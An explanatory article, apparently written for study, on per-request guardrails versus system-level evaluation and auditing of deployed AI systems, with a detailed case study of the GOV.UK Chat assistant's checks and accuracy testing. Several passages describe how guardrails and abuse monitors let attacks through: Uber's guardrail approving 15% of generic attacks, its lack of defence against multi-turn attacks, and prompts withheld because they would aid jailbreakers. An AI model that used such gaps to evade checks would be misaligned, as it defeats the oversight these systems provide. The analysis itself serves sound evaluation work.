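# Per-request guardrails and system-level evaluation and auditing of deployed AI systems

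## Checks on single requests and measures across many

An organisation that deploys an AI system, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions, can keep it under control by checking each request as it happens and by measuring and reviewing the system across many requests over time. A guardrail is an automatic check on a single request or answer that can block, change or redirect it before the user receives the result. System-level evaluation measures how the whole deployed system behaves over many requests, usually as a rate with a margin of error. An audit is a review of a system or its records against stated criteria by people who did not make the decisions under review.

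A guardrail can stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer even if nobody knows how common such answers are. To find out how common they are, or how many get past the guardrail, someone has to examine many answers together, usually after customers have read them.

### How a guardrail decides

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, such as replies in a conversation. Developers often place a classifier alongside it, a model that assigns an input to a category, such as harmful or harmless, usually through a score. The operator chooses a threshold, the score above which the check acts. With a threshold of 0.8, a message that scores 0.85 for harmfulness is blocked, while one that scores 0.75 passes.

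Some of these decisions will be wrong. A false positive is a harmless item that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful or wrong item that it lets through. Lowering the threshold in the example would catch more harmful messages but also stop more harmless ones, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Guardrails also check for inaccuracy. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant documents and the language model then answers from them. Guardrails can check these answers for groundedness, the degree to which the source text supports their claims (the tests of GOV.UK Chat, described later, show how evaluators calculate it). AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, gives an example. The source text names London as the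 capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "London" is ungrounded. An answer that London is the capital of the UK is grounded but irrelevant to the question.

The AWS check gives every answer one score for grounding and another for relevance. If both thresholds are set to 0.7, it blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either. AWS offers two versions of the check. The older version lowers the grounding score for any information in the answer that is not in the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The newer version tolerates both. Because the same answer can score differently in each version, AWS advises customers who switch to test their thresholds on their own data first.

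Guardrails that check each request have to work quickly. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks that Uber runs on its customer-facing AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. One check examines the user's request before it reaches the agent, and another examines the agent's response before it reaches the user. Because the user waits for both, the team wanted 90% of the model calls behind them to finish within 100 milliseconds. That limit influenced how many attacks got through. The model that Uber deployed took a median of 95 milliseconds and approved 15% of a set of generic attacks. A slower candidate took a median of 150 milliseconds and approved 7%, but it also rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

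### What evaluators and auditors work from

Evaluators have no such deadline. They can run the system on a representative test set, a fixed collection of inputs chosen so that results on it estimate results on real requests. They can also sample production traffic, the requests that users send. Either way, someone must decide which answers were good. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. LLM judges also make mistakes. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used several judges to count unsupported claims ("hallucinations") and found that pairs of judges agreed poorly, so it treats their labels as measurements by a model, not as the truth.

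Monitoring is measurement that continues while the system is in use, to reveal changes and rare failures. An auditor may also need a trace, the linked record of every step that led from one request to one result. With a good trace, an auditor can examine a single disputed answer long after the event, so audits can cover individual cases as well as averages. A later section on Air Canada's chatbot describes what a trace must contain.

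| | Guardrail | System-level evaluation and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit examined | One request or one answer | Many requests together, or the system's records; an audit may also reconstruct one disputed case |
| Moment of action | During use, before the user receives the result | Before launch, at intervals during use, or after a complaint |
| Evidence available | The text of the request or answer, any source passages, and whatever else the system can supply in a fraction of a second | Labelled samples, traces, complaints, comparisons between periods or groups of users |
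| Power to act | Blocks, changes or redirects the item at hand | Cannot recall a delivered answer; gives grounds for changing the model, the threshold or the guardrail, or for withdrawing the system |
| Typical failure | Passes a bad item or blocks a good one, and leaves no sign of the mistake | Arrives too late for the person affected, or rests on a sample unlike the real requests |

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes criteria for deciding which rules suit a guardrail. A rule should be checked during use if the harm would be hard to undo, the system can observe the relevant facts before it acts, and applying the rule takes little judgement. Koch applies these criteria to a hypothetical purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders. Software can easily check a supplier against an approved list, or hold an order above 5,000 euros until a person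 signs it off. Koch leaves the fairness of the agent's supplier rankings to periodic audit and human review, because "fair" is too open-ended to encode as a test before each action. A difference in how a system treats groups also may not show in any single decision. The criteria are a design aid, and Koch has not yet tried them on a live deployment.

### An example with 10,000 answers

An invented example shows how the two kinds of control fit together. A chatbot produces 10,000 answers, of which 300 (3%) are ungrounded and 9,700 are grounded. A guardrail checks them all, catching 80% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly blocking 2% of the grounded ones.

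| | Ungrounded | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 240 | 194 | 434 |
| Delivered | 60 | 9,506 | 9,566 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Without the guardrail, 3% of the answers that users received would have been ungrounded. With it, the rate is 60 out of 9,566, or about 0.6%. The guardrail also blocked 194 good answers, which make up about 45% of everything it blocked. That share is high even though the guardrail is wrong about only 2% of good answers, because good answers outnumber bad ones by more than thirty to one. A small share of the good answers is therefore nearly as many as a large share of the bad ones.

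When the chatbot improves, a larger share of the guardrail's blocks are mistakes. Suppose a better model cuts the ungrounded share from 3% to 1% and the guardrail does not change. The guardrail now stops 80 bad answers and 198 good ones, so about 71% of its blocks are mistakes. An operator who looked only at complaints about blocked answers might conclude that the guardrail had become worse.

Real detectors can do worse than the invented one. *HalluGuard* (2025) presents a small model for finding ungrounded answers and reports that it caught 77.7% of them and correctly passed 90.7% of the grounded ones. If those rates held for the 10,000 answers above, the model would block about 233 bad answers and about 902 good ones, so roughly four in five of its blocks would be mistakes. The checker in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found 85.8% of the unsupported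 claims, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Human annotators had marked 80.8% of the answers in that test as containing a hallucination, compared with 34.9% in the full collection from which they came. Faults are rarer in ordinary traffic, so an even smaller share of the checker's flags would probably be right there.

A detector's score also depends on the test, so a high score on one benchmark can lead a buyer to expect too much. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of bad items a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The invented guardrail has an F1 of about 0.65. On HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, every detector scored above 0.8 and one reached 0.996. On benchmarks of retrieval-augmented answers with naturally occurring errors, all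 five scored below 0.7. On one of those benchmarks, their scores also fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters.

### Why a block rate is not an error rate

The guardrail blocked 434 of 10,000 answers, a block rate of 4.34%, which an operator can read directly from its log. That rate depends on three quantities: the share of answers that are ungrounded (*p*), the share of ungrounded answers that the guardrail catches (*c*) and the share of grounded answers that it wrongly blocks (*f*).

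block rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* = 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0434

The log gives the left-hand side but none of the three values on the right, and many combinations of those values produce the same result. A guardrail that blocked 434 of every 10,000 answers at random would have the same block rate. It would stop about 13 bad answers and 421 good ones, and the error rate among delivered answers would remain at 3%.

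Pal and colleagues record how often Uber's guardrail allows and blocks requests, and how often a new version disagrees with the current one, but they use those figures only to find examples worth investigating. To estimate false positives and false negatives, they require examples with known labels or samples that someone has judged independently.

Such labels take a lot of work to collect. Suppose reviewers label 500 of the 10,000 answers, drawn at random and including the blocked ones. About 485 will be grounded, which is enough to estimate the 2% rate at which grounded answers are blocked to within about 1.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Only about 15 will be ungrounded, and a catch rate of 80% measured on 15 answers has a margin of error of about 20 points. To narrow that to 5 points, reviewers would need about 246 ungrounded answers. Since only 3% of answers are ungrounded, they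 would have to label around 8,200 to find that many. Reviewing only the blocked answers would take less work and show that 45% of them were fine, but it would not find the 60 ungrounded answers that were delivered. A random sample of 500 from the 9,566 delivered answers would contain about three of them.

Uber's team concentrates its review where mistakes are likely. A stronger judge model receives the interaction and a description of the agent's purpose, but not the guardrail's decision, and gives its own verdict. Cases where the judge and guardrail disagree go to independent adjudication, along with a sample of cases where they agree, because both models can make the same mistake. New rules first run in "shadow mode", processing real traffic without affecting what users receive. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less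 than 2%. These are Uber's measurements of its own system, and no outside party has published a check of them.

Even when requests are labelled, a guardrail's error rate depends on what the labellers count as an error. In Uber's benchmark, some messages combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of these. Its rate of wrongful blocks over the whole benchmark, for the same decisions, is 3.6% if the evaluators say it should have blocked these messages and 17.1% if they say it should have served the legitimate part. This is one reason why an audit needs criteria written down beforehand.

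### Conversations, accounts and sequences of actions

Some checks run while the system is in use but examine more than one message. They are most clearly needed for agents, which carry out long series of steps. Koch notes that each of an agent's steps can look harmless while their combined result is unacceptable. A guardrail that judges each message alone cannot assess that combined result. Uber's guardrail judges each turn separately. Pal and colleagues do not claim that it resists attacks spread over several turns, and they list checks on whole conversations as future work.

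Microsoft checks both single requests and patterns of use in the service through which it rents out language models. According to its privacy documentation, guardrails (formerly called content filters) check each prompt and answer as the model produces text. A separate abuse-monitoring system looks for recurring content or behaviour in a customer's use. Like a guardrail, it starts with classifiers that label individual prompts and answers by type and severity of harm. Software then scores the customer's pattern of use. Factors that raise the score include frequency, severity and signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, which are inputs meant to make a model give answers that its rules forbid.

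After a high score, another model usually reviews a sample of the flagged material, and a Microsoft employee may examine it if the automated review is not confident enough. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who normally has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend the customer if they do neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. These steps take place over the life of the account, after individual answers have gone out, so they can end a campaign of misuse but cannot take back its first answers.

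Scoring patterns of flags has a statistical advantage over reacting to single flags. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has about an 87% chance of being flagged at least once, so one flag is almost no evidence against that user. The chance of ten or more flags is below one in ten thousand. But real mistakes tend to cluster. A nurse who asks about drug doses all day may set off the same false alarm repeatedly, and a count of flags cannot distinguish her from someone with bad intentions. This is a good reason to have a person or a second model read the messages before anyone suspends the account.

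Wider checks also need more data about people. The customers of such services are often companies with many users of their own, and Microsoft offers these companies a report listing individual users with a suspected pattern of abuse. The report depends on the user information that the company sends with each request. Customers with highly confidential material can apply for monitoring without human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

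### The commercial services

Both kinds of control existed before the present market. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, published a framework for internal algorithmic auditing, in which a company's own staff review a system at each stage of its development. The first widely used guardrail tools for language models followed in 2023, with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for writing rules, and Meta's Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

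By 2026 the large providers offered guardrails as a standard part of their services. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared four providers' documentation from May 2026 and found four different designs. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails is a paid layer in which the customer sets categories and thresholds. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and notifies the customer's software when it refuses a request. OpenAI has a free Moderation API, a classifier that developers can call before or after the main model, and its toolkit for building agents adds guardrails on inputs, outputs and tool use. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose among five blocking levels for each of four kinds of harm, but customers cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure service on the grounds that it mostly repackages OpenAI's.

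Amazon, Google and OpenAI have also offered tools for system-level evaluation, although OpenAI has scheduled its Evals platform to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close a month later. According to Ansari, none of the three providers signs the results cryptographically, so outside readers of a report have to trust whoever ran the evaluation. Ansari rates both output filtering and evaluation reporting as "currently deployable", meaning that a commercial product exists. He assesses effectiveness separately, judging thirteen of the twenty control mechanisms he examines adequate against a user with few resources who tries to misuse a system, and three adequate against a user with the resources of a state.

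The providers keep some of the records a later review would need, but only for a limited time. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. If a customer receives a complaint about an answer after that, an auditor would depend on whatever the customer had stored.

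## GOV.UK Chat in operation: checks before and after each answer

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's assistant for questions about public services, such as tax, benefits and driving. It uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer from the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the assistant and has published blog posts, engineering notes and code that show where each check takes place.

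### From prototype to launch

GDS dates the first prototype to July 2023 in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It tested the prototype in five phases. The first three took place inside government and included red teaming, in which colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, based on a survey with 157 responses. But the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and a few contained hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

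GDS then ran two public pilots. The first, which it announced in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), was on the website. Selected pages for businesses linked to Chat, and people joined through a waiting list. For the second, GDS put Chat inside a test version of the GOV.UK phone app. The counts for both pilots come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| Version | Who could use it | Use | Language model |
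|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2023 | Invited users | 1,000 people invited | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | Visitors to selected business pages, through a waiting list | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
| App pilot, October 2025 | Testers with iPhones | 641 users, 2,670 questions in four weeks | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) |
| Public release, from March 2026 | All users of the GOV.UK app | More than 7,800 people and 15,000 questions by 14 May | A Claude model (Anthropic) |

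GDS opened Chat to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. Its usage figures for those seven weeks average about 300 questions a day (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). GDS also said there that performance matched the recent pilot, but gave no measurements. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, published in August 2026, describes the app's design but gives no newer usage figures.

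The government hopes Chat will be used much more heavily. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* cites an official estimate that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day. The department responsible for Chat says up to half of those calls concern questions that Chat could deal with.

GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025, gives the fullest account of how Chat works, but it covers the app pilot, and the launched service may differ. GDS's developer page, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, is dated 22 April 2026 and so describes the guardrails as they stood after the public release.

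### The checks on a question

In the pilot version of GOV.UK Chat, software first searched the user's question for common forms of personal data, such as phone numbers, email addresses and bank card numbers. It used regular expressions, which are rules that describe patterns of characters. For example, text with an @ symbol in the middle and no spaces counted as an email address, and a string of 16 digits counted as a card number. If the software found a single match, the system rejected the whole question and told the user. The question "I've just had a baby, do you know what help I can get?", an example that GDS gives in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), would pass because it contains no such pattern.

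This check is quick and predictable, but it can recognise only data with a fixed format. It would let through a parent's question that included the baby's name and diagnosis, but block one that contained a harmless 16-digit reference number. In *GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions* (2025), GDS warns users that the system will process any personal data that its filters miss. At the launch, GDS made the stronger claim that the system filters out "any personal information that may be provided", which a check for common formats cannot guarantee.

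If a question passes, the system saves it and a language model classifies what the user wants, a step GDS calls routing. The model chooses from a fixed set of responses. For example, it classifies "Hi, how are you?" as a greeting, which needs no search of the guidance. If a user asks for personal advice, which Chat does not give, the router aims to suggest another way forward. Chat can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. GDS added that response after the web pilot, in which some people had received no answer because of how they phrased their questions.

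The router can therefore wrongly stop a question from reaching the guidance. "Should I register for VAT?" sounds like a request for advice, but GOV.UK publishes the rules that decide when a business must register. By March 2026, Chat was answering 88% of the questions within its scope. That figure does not show how many of the remaining 12% failed at the router, in the search or at the final check.

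The launched service also has a jailbreak check. A language model receives the user's question and returns a pass or a fail. GDS does not say on its developer page what a user sees when a question fails.

### Finding the guidance and checking the answer

The question about the baby is a genuine request for information, so the system searches for relevant guidance. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS excludes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, which left about 100,000 pages in the pilot version. GDS divided these into roughly 700,000 "chunks". GDS's *govuk-chat*, the guide to the program code, explains that a chunk is usually one heading and the text under it.

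Another model converts the question and every chunk into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The system finds the chunks closest to the question, then re-ranks them using weights that GDS assigned to different types of document, which favour current and relevant guidance. For the new parent, the search should find material from the tax, benefits and education departments.

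Claude then writes an answer from those chunks. Its instructions are to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it uses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, Chat can give a partial answer that directs the user to the most relevant page. In the launched service, the model also receives the user's earlier messages as context, according to GDS's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). In the same document, GDS advises users to clear the chat before changing the subject so that its answers are more accurate.

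The model might not follow the instruction to use only the guidance, so a second call to a language model checks the finished answer before the user sees it. In the pilot version, this check covered tone, language and quality, and looked for advice that Chat should not give and personal data that the pattern check had missed. If the answer failed, the system withheld it.

The April 2026 developer page describes a numbered list of rules, with examples including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The check returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" with the numbers of the rules it broke. None of the examples is a groundedness test like the one AWS sells, but GDS keeps the full list private, so it may include one. An answer could state the wrong deadline in a polite, neutral tone without breaking any published rule.

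An answer that passes the checks reaches the user with links to the GOV.UK pages it is based on. GDS first added the links so that developers could see which pages the system had found, then noticed that test users followed them too (*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). The terms of the app pilot make users responsible for checking the accuracy of answers. The only review described in the GDS record's entry on human review is the user's own reading of the linked pages.

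That safeguard works only if users know they need it. In early tests, some people believed an answer from GOV.UK could not be wrong, or that they would spot any mistake themselves. GDS rewrote the introductory messages several times, and in later research just under 80% of participants understood that Chat could give inaccurate information. The launched app has three introductory screens, one of which tells users to check answers against the sources.

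### The 2024 decision on output guardrails

The check on finished answers dates from July 2024. Red teaming had exposed problems that GDS did not think it could fix by rewriting the model's instructions. GDS compared three designs for the check in an engineering note, *Output guardrails* (2024).

| Design | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Several model calls, one for each rule | Easier to see which rule caused a block; each rule can use a different model | Slower and more expensive; more likely to reach the provider's limits on use |
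| One model call with all the rules in a single prompt | Faster and cheaper; uses less of the provider's allowance | Harder to see why an answer failed; a complex prompt may not work reliably |
| A fine-tuned model, given extra training on synthetic questions and answers | More accurate and better suited to the task | Extra running costs; needs a large training set and later retraining |

GDS chose to run a combined check in a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly because it wanted enough time for testing before the web pilot. In its trials, the combined check was accurate and used less time and computing than separate calls. The evidence against fine-tuning was weaker, because GDS had done only preliminary work on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. It accepted that stopping there would leave it without an evidence-based comparison.

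The team also considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but decided on one general message saying that the answer had triggered a guardrail. This message gives attackers little useful information, but it leaves ordinary users unsure whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. GDS acknowledged that it had not yet designed these messages as carefully as the rest of the service.

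GDS had not established how often the guardrail would be wrong. It wrote that it still had to assess the effect on the live service, especially of false positives, which would make Chat less useful. It considered false negatives acceptable in a closed pilot, but that argument is much weaker now that anyone with the app can use Chat. Neither the developer page of April 2026 nor *Developing GOV.UK Chat* gives a rate for either kind of error.

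False positives can accumulate when a guardrail has many rules. If five rules each wrongly blocked 1% of good answers, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block about 4.9%. Checking each rule in a separate model call would have the same problem, but developers could more easily find the rule responsible.

The launched service still checks all the rules in one call, although it now uses Claude. The check returns the number of each broken rule, so developers can recover some of the transparency that GDS expected to lose in 2024. They can also copy the prompt into Anthropic's testing tool and ask the model to explain its verdict. The explanation may help them find a badly worded rule, but it is not a reliable account of what produced the verdict because the model writes it afterwards.

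### The cost of checking whole answers

GDS reported in March 2026, shortly before the public release, that users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. That covers the whole process from question to answer, and GDS did not say how much of the time the guardrails take. Uber's guardrail takes a fraction of a second, but it makes only one check on one message. Some of GOV.UK Chat's steps have to run in order, because the model cannot write an answer until the search has finished, and the output guardrail cannot check the answer until it is written.

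GDS attributes part of the wait to recent models, which are more powerful than earlier ones but slower. It puts accuracy ahead of speed, and found that users considered the wait acceptable but would have preferred faster answers. In a study with 144 participants, GDS tested four speeds and three ways of presenting a response, and satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers.

One remedy is streaming, which shows the first part of an answer while the model is still generating the rest. Users can start reading sooner, even if the full answer takes just as long. Streaming did well in user tests, but GDS says it would first have to redesign some of its guardrails, which it expects to take substantial work.

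Streaming is hard to combine with the output guardrail, which checks a complete answer before anyone sees it. The user might already have read three paragraphs when the fourth broke a rule, and the system could only remove the text from the screen afterwards.

GDS could instead hold back each paragraph until it had passed a check. A five-paragraph answer would need five checks rather than one, and each check would probably have to include the earlier paragraphs, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on what came before it. This would bring back the costs and usage limits that led GDS to choose a single call in 2024. Checking by paragraph would also miss some problems until late in the answer. For example, the new parent could read in the first paragraph that a payment is available, then find a condition in a later paragraph that rules them out.

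### Stored conversations and live monitoring

In the pilot version, GDS stored users' questions, the answers and details of the individual model responses for 12 months in an encrypted database. Users could clear their conversation history from their phones, but GDS kept the server copy for the full 12 months, according to its *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* of October 2025. A code from GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in system, linked each person's conversations. Amazon's cloud service hosted the Claude model in accounts that GDS controlled, and Anthropic had no access to the conversations.

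Members of the GDS team that monitored and analysed Chat's responses could read stored conversations with permission. They used an administration system to review answer quality and malicious use, and the system logged their access for audit. The team also analysed questions and answers in BigQuery, Google's service for searching large collections of data. In February 2026, shortly before the public release, GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat* still listed an administration site where the team could observe users' behaviour.

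If these records include the answers that the output guardrail withheld, reviewers can read a sample and estimate how many were withheld wrongly. They cannot do the same for the pattern check, because the pilot system saved only the questions that passed it. This protects users who typed a card number by mistake, but it also removes the evidence of wrongful rejections.

GDS had originally planned to keep some records for longer. *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) proposed exporting data to long-term storage, partly to log the system's behaviour "in case of any liability issues". The 2025 pilot had a 12-month limit, so a user who discovered the effects of a wrong tax answer 18 months later would have found no copy on the server. The pilot record also describes no appeals process, on the grounds that Chat only summarises guidance and does not make decisions.

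GDS uses software to track the launched service's performance and flag possible safety or quality problems for people to review. The code for identifying unintended responses is in a separate private repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*. In its public account of the monitoring, GDS does not say what triggers a flag, how many answers staff review or how quickly they review them. Analysts also read conversation logs to find patterns of failure, which GDS considers essential because overall scores can hide the reasons for poor answers.

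At about 300 questions a day, a small team could read a substantial share of the conversations. If Chat took over a tenth of the 100,000 daily calls that some call centres receive, it would handle 10,000 more questions a day. Staff would then depend much more on automatic flags to find bad answers, and a problem the software missed could go unnoticed for longer.

In January 2025 GDS decided to publish GOV.UK Chat's program logic but keep the prompts and some of the configuration private. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that GDS's jailbreak tests had shown the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. GDS also feared that publishing the prompts would damage its reputation, because they contain inflammatory examples of how the system should not behave. An outside auditor can therefore read the code that runs the output guardrail, but needs GDS's permission to see the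 rules it applies.

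## GOV.UK Chat under test: measuring groundedness and safety

Staff at the Government Digital Service (GDS) can read stored conversations to see how GOV.UK Chat handled particular questions. They also need suitable test questions, a definition of a right answer and a consistent way to score to estimate how often Chat's answers are right. GDS combines automated tests, expert review of conversations and live monitoring. It runs the automated tests when it changes Chat, and it abandons changes that don't help.

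### Building a representative test set

The best source of test questions is a random sample of production traffic. Before launch, developers have to use questions from pilots instead, whose users may differ from the later public. GOV.UK Chat's web pilot recruited people through business pages, so a sample of its 23,838 questions would probably contain too many about business. After the public release, GDS found that demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

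Developers can also generate questions. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built 22,066 questions and answers about British government services from the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 wrote the questions as people of different ages, incomes and levels of education might ask them. Generated questions tend to be stiffer than real ones, so the team modelled their style on posts in online forums, mostly Reddit. The team generated nine questions for each page, so a topic with 100 GOV.UK pages would get ten times as many questions as a topic with ten, even if the public asked about both equally often.

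A test set should cover topics in proportion to how often users ask about them, but this leaves few questions on rare topics. If 2% of real questions concern visas, a set of 1,000 would contain only 20 about them. The developers could include 200 instead and give each one a tenth of the normal weight in the overall score. Suppose the system gets 70% of visa questions right and 92% of the others. The weighted score is then about 92%, which is the correct estimate for real traffic. Without the weights it would be 88%.

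Each question needs an ideal answer, and GDS has written these for its own test set. Writing them is hard because a single GOV.UK page often gives different rules for different people, such as those under 18 or those who are not British citizens. Majithia and colleagues score models against a short expected answer because a judge that compared an answer with the whole page would first have to work out which rules applied to the person asking. But any mistake in an expected answer makes the scores based on it wrong. In CitizenQuery, Qwen generated both the questions and the expected answers, and three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs.

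The set also needs questions that the system should decline, or it will reward a system that answers everything. For GOV.UK Chat, these would include requests for personal advice and questions that the guidance does not cover. For an ambiguous question, the ideal response might be a clarifying question. The 11 models that Majithia and colleagues tested declined fewer than 2% of the questions in CitizenQuery, but every question in it has an expected answer, so this does not show whether the models would decline a question that GOV.UK does not answer.

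Developers have to refresh the test set because users' questions and the guidance both change. Majithia and colleagues expect parts of their benchmark to go out of date almost immediately, and they plan regular updates. *search-api-v2-beta-features* (2026), the technical documentation for GOV.UK's ordinary site search, describes how the search team builds new test sets each month from the results that users click on, then leaves them unchanged until the next month. Scores often jump when a new set arrives, so the team also runs the previous month's set. If the scores on the November set are the same on 30 November and 1 December, any jump comes from the new questions rather than a change in the search engine. Clicks give the search team labels with little extra work, but a chatbot has no equivalent, because a user who believes a wrong answer may simply leave.

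Developers who adjust a system against the same questions for months can also raise its score without improving the service. They can guard against this by keeping some questions back for occasional use, and CitizenQuery includes a private portion. GDS has not published any of its test sets, so outsiders cannot check how closely the sets match real use.

### Six criteria and component tests

GDS set six criteria for Chat and wanted each new version to improve on at least one without getting worse on the others. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a user who asks how to apply for a passport.

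| Criterion | What GDS requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer keeps to the guidance that the system found | It adds a delivery time that the guidance does not mention |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and Chat handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains how to report a stolen passport |
| Factual accuracy | GOV.UK confirms every fact | It gives last year's fee |
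| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | It leaves out the photographs |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It gives different fees on different days |
| Reputational safety | The answer is not inappropriate or inaccurate in a way that would embarrass the government | It adds a joke about a minister |

The team also tests parts of Chat separately, because a wrong answer may come from the router, the search or the model that writes the text. *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the guide to the team's testing tool, describes the usual procedure. Each test runs a set of inputs through Chat and compares the actual outputs with the expected ones.

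GDS measures precision and recall for components that sort questions into categories, such as the router. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test questions are requests for personal advice. The router labels 110 questions as advice requests, and 80 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 80 out of 110, or 73%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The 30 wrong labels would keep ordinary questions from reaching the guidance, while the 20 missed requests might receive advice that Chat should not give. GDS has not published either figure for its real router.

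An LLM judge scores complete answers for factual precision, factual recall, relevance and groundedness. Factual precision usually means the share of an answer's facts that are correct, and factual recall usually means the share of the ideal answer's facts that the answer includes. People then review answers for accuracy, completeness and the quality of the interaction, and GDS uses these reviews to estimate Chat's overall performance.

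### From 76% to 90% accuracy

In the web pilot, reviewers scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the app pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within Chat's scope. GDS reported in March 2026 that accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS combined the judgements of subject experts with automated tools.

Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The 10% rated inaccurate therefore includes many answers that were useful but covered only part of the question, as well as answers that were wrong. GDS did not say how many there were of each.

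If the 90% came from a random sample of 1,338 answers, its margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 1.6 points:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,338) = 0.016

GDS does not say that the 90% came from exactly those answers. The true margin would also be somewhat wider, because the answers came from at most 641 people. Someone who asks three questions about the same benefit may get the same mistake three times, which gives less information than three separate mistakes. The margin for a single topic is much wider. If a tenth of the answers were about tax, a 90% score on those 134 would have a margin of about 5 points.

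Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point rise. If the 76% came from the 1,084 pairs in the web pilot, the difference between the two scores would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But the two pilots attracted different users with different questions, so part of the rise might come from easier questions. GDS attributes the rise to its data scientists' work and to better language models. Running both versions on the same questions could confirm this, but GDS has not said whether it did so. GDS also claims that Chat matched industry benchmarks and beat widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government, but it did not name the benchmarks or the assistants.

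The accuracy figure also needs to be read alongside the 88% answer rate. If 90% of the answers were accurate, about 79 of every 100 questions within Chat's scope received an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer. At 10,000 such questions a day, Chat would give nearly 900 inaccurate answers. A developer could improve the accuracy score by making Chat decline more of the difficult questions, which is why GDS's criteria include the answer rate.

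### Calculating groundedness

Evaluators usually calculate groundedness, which some call faithfulness, in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The model compares each claim with the source text that the system used.
3. The software divides the number of acceptable claims by the total number of claims.

The result depends on which claims count as acceptable. Suppose an answer about passports contains ten claims. The sources support seven, do not mention two and contradict one.

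| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A claim needs support in the sources | 7 ÷ 10 | 0.7 |
| A claim fails only if the sources contradict it | (7 + 2) ÷ 10 | 0.9 |

Ragas, a method that Shahul Es and colleagues published in 2023, counts an answer as faithful if the source text supports its claims. They tested it on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, with two answers to each question. Its choice of the more faithful answer matched the human annotators' choice 95% of the time. The test was fairly easy because a model had written one answer in each pair from the source text and the other without it.

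GDS uses the more lenient rule. *Add faithfulness metric* (2025), a public proposal to change Chat's code, sets out the procedure. A language model extracts "truths" from the sources and claims from the answer, then gives each claim a verdict of "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). Only a "no" verdict lowers the score. The developer, who uses the name chaecramb, took this rule from DeepEval, a widely used testing library.

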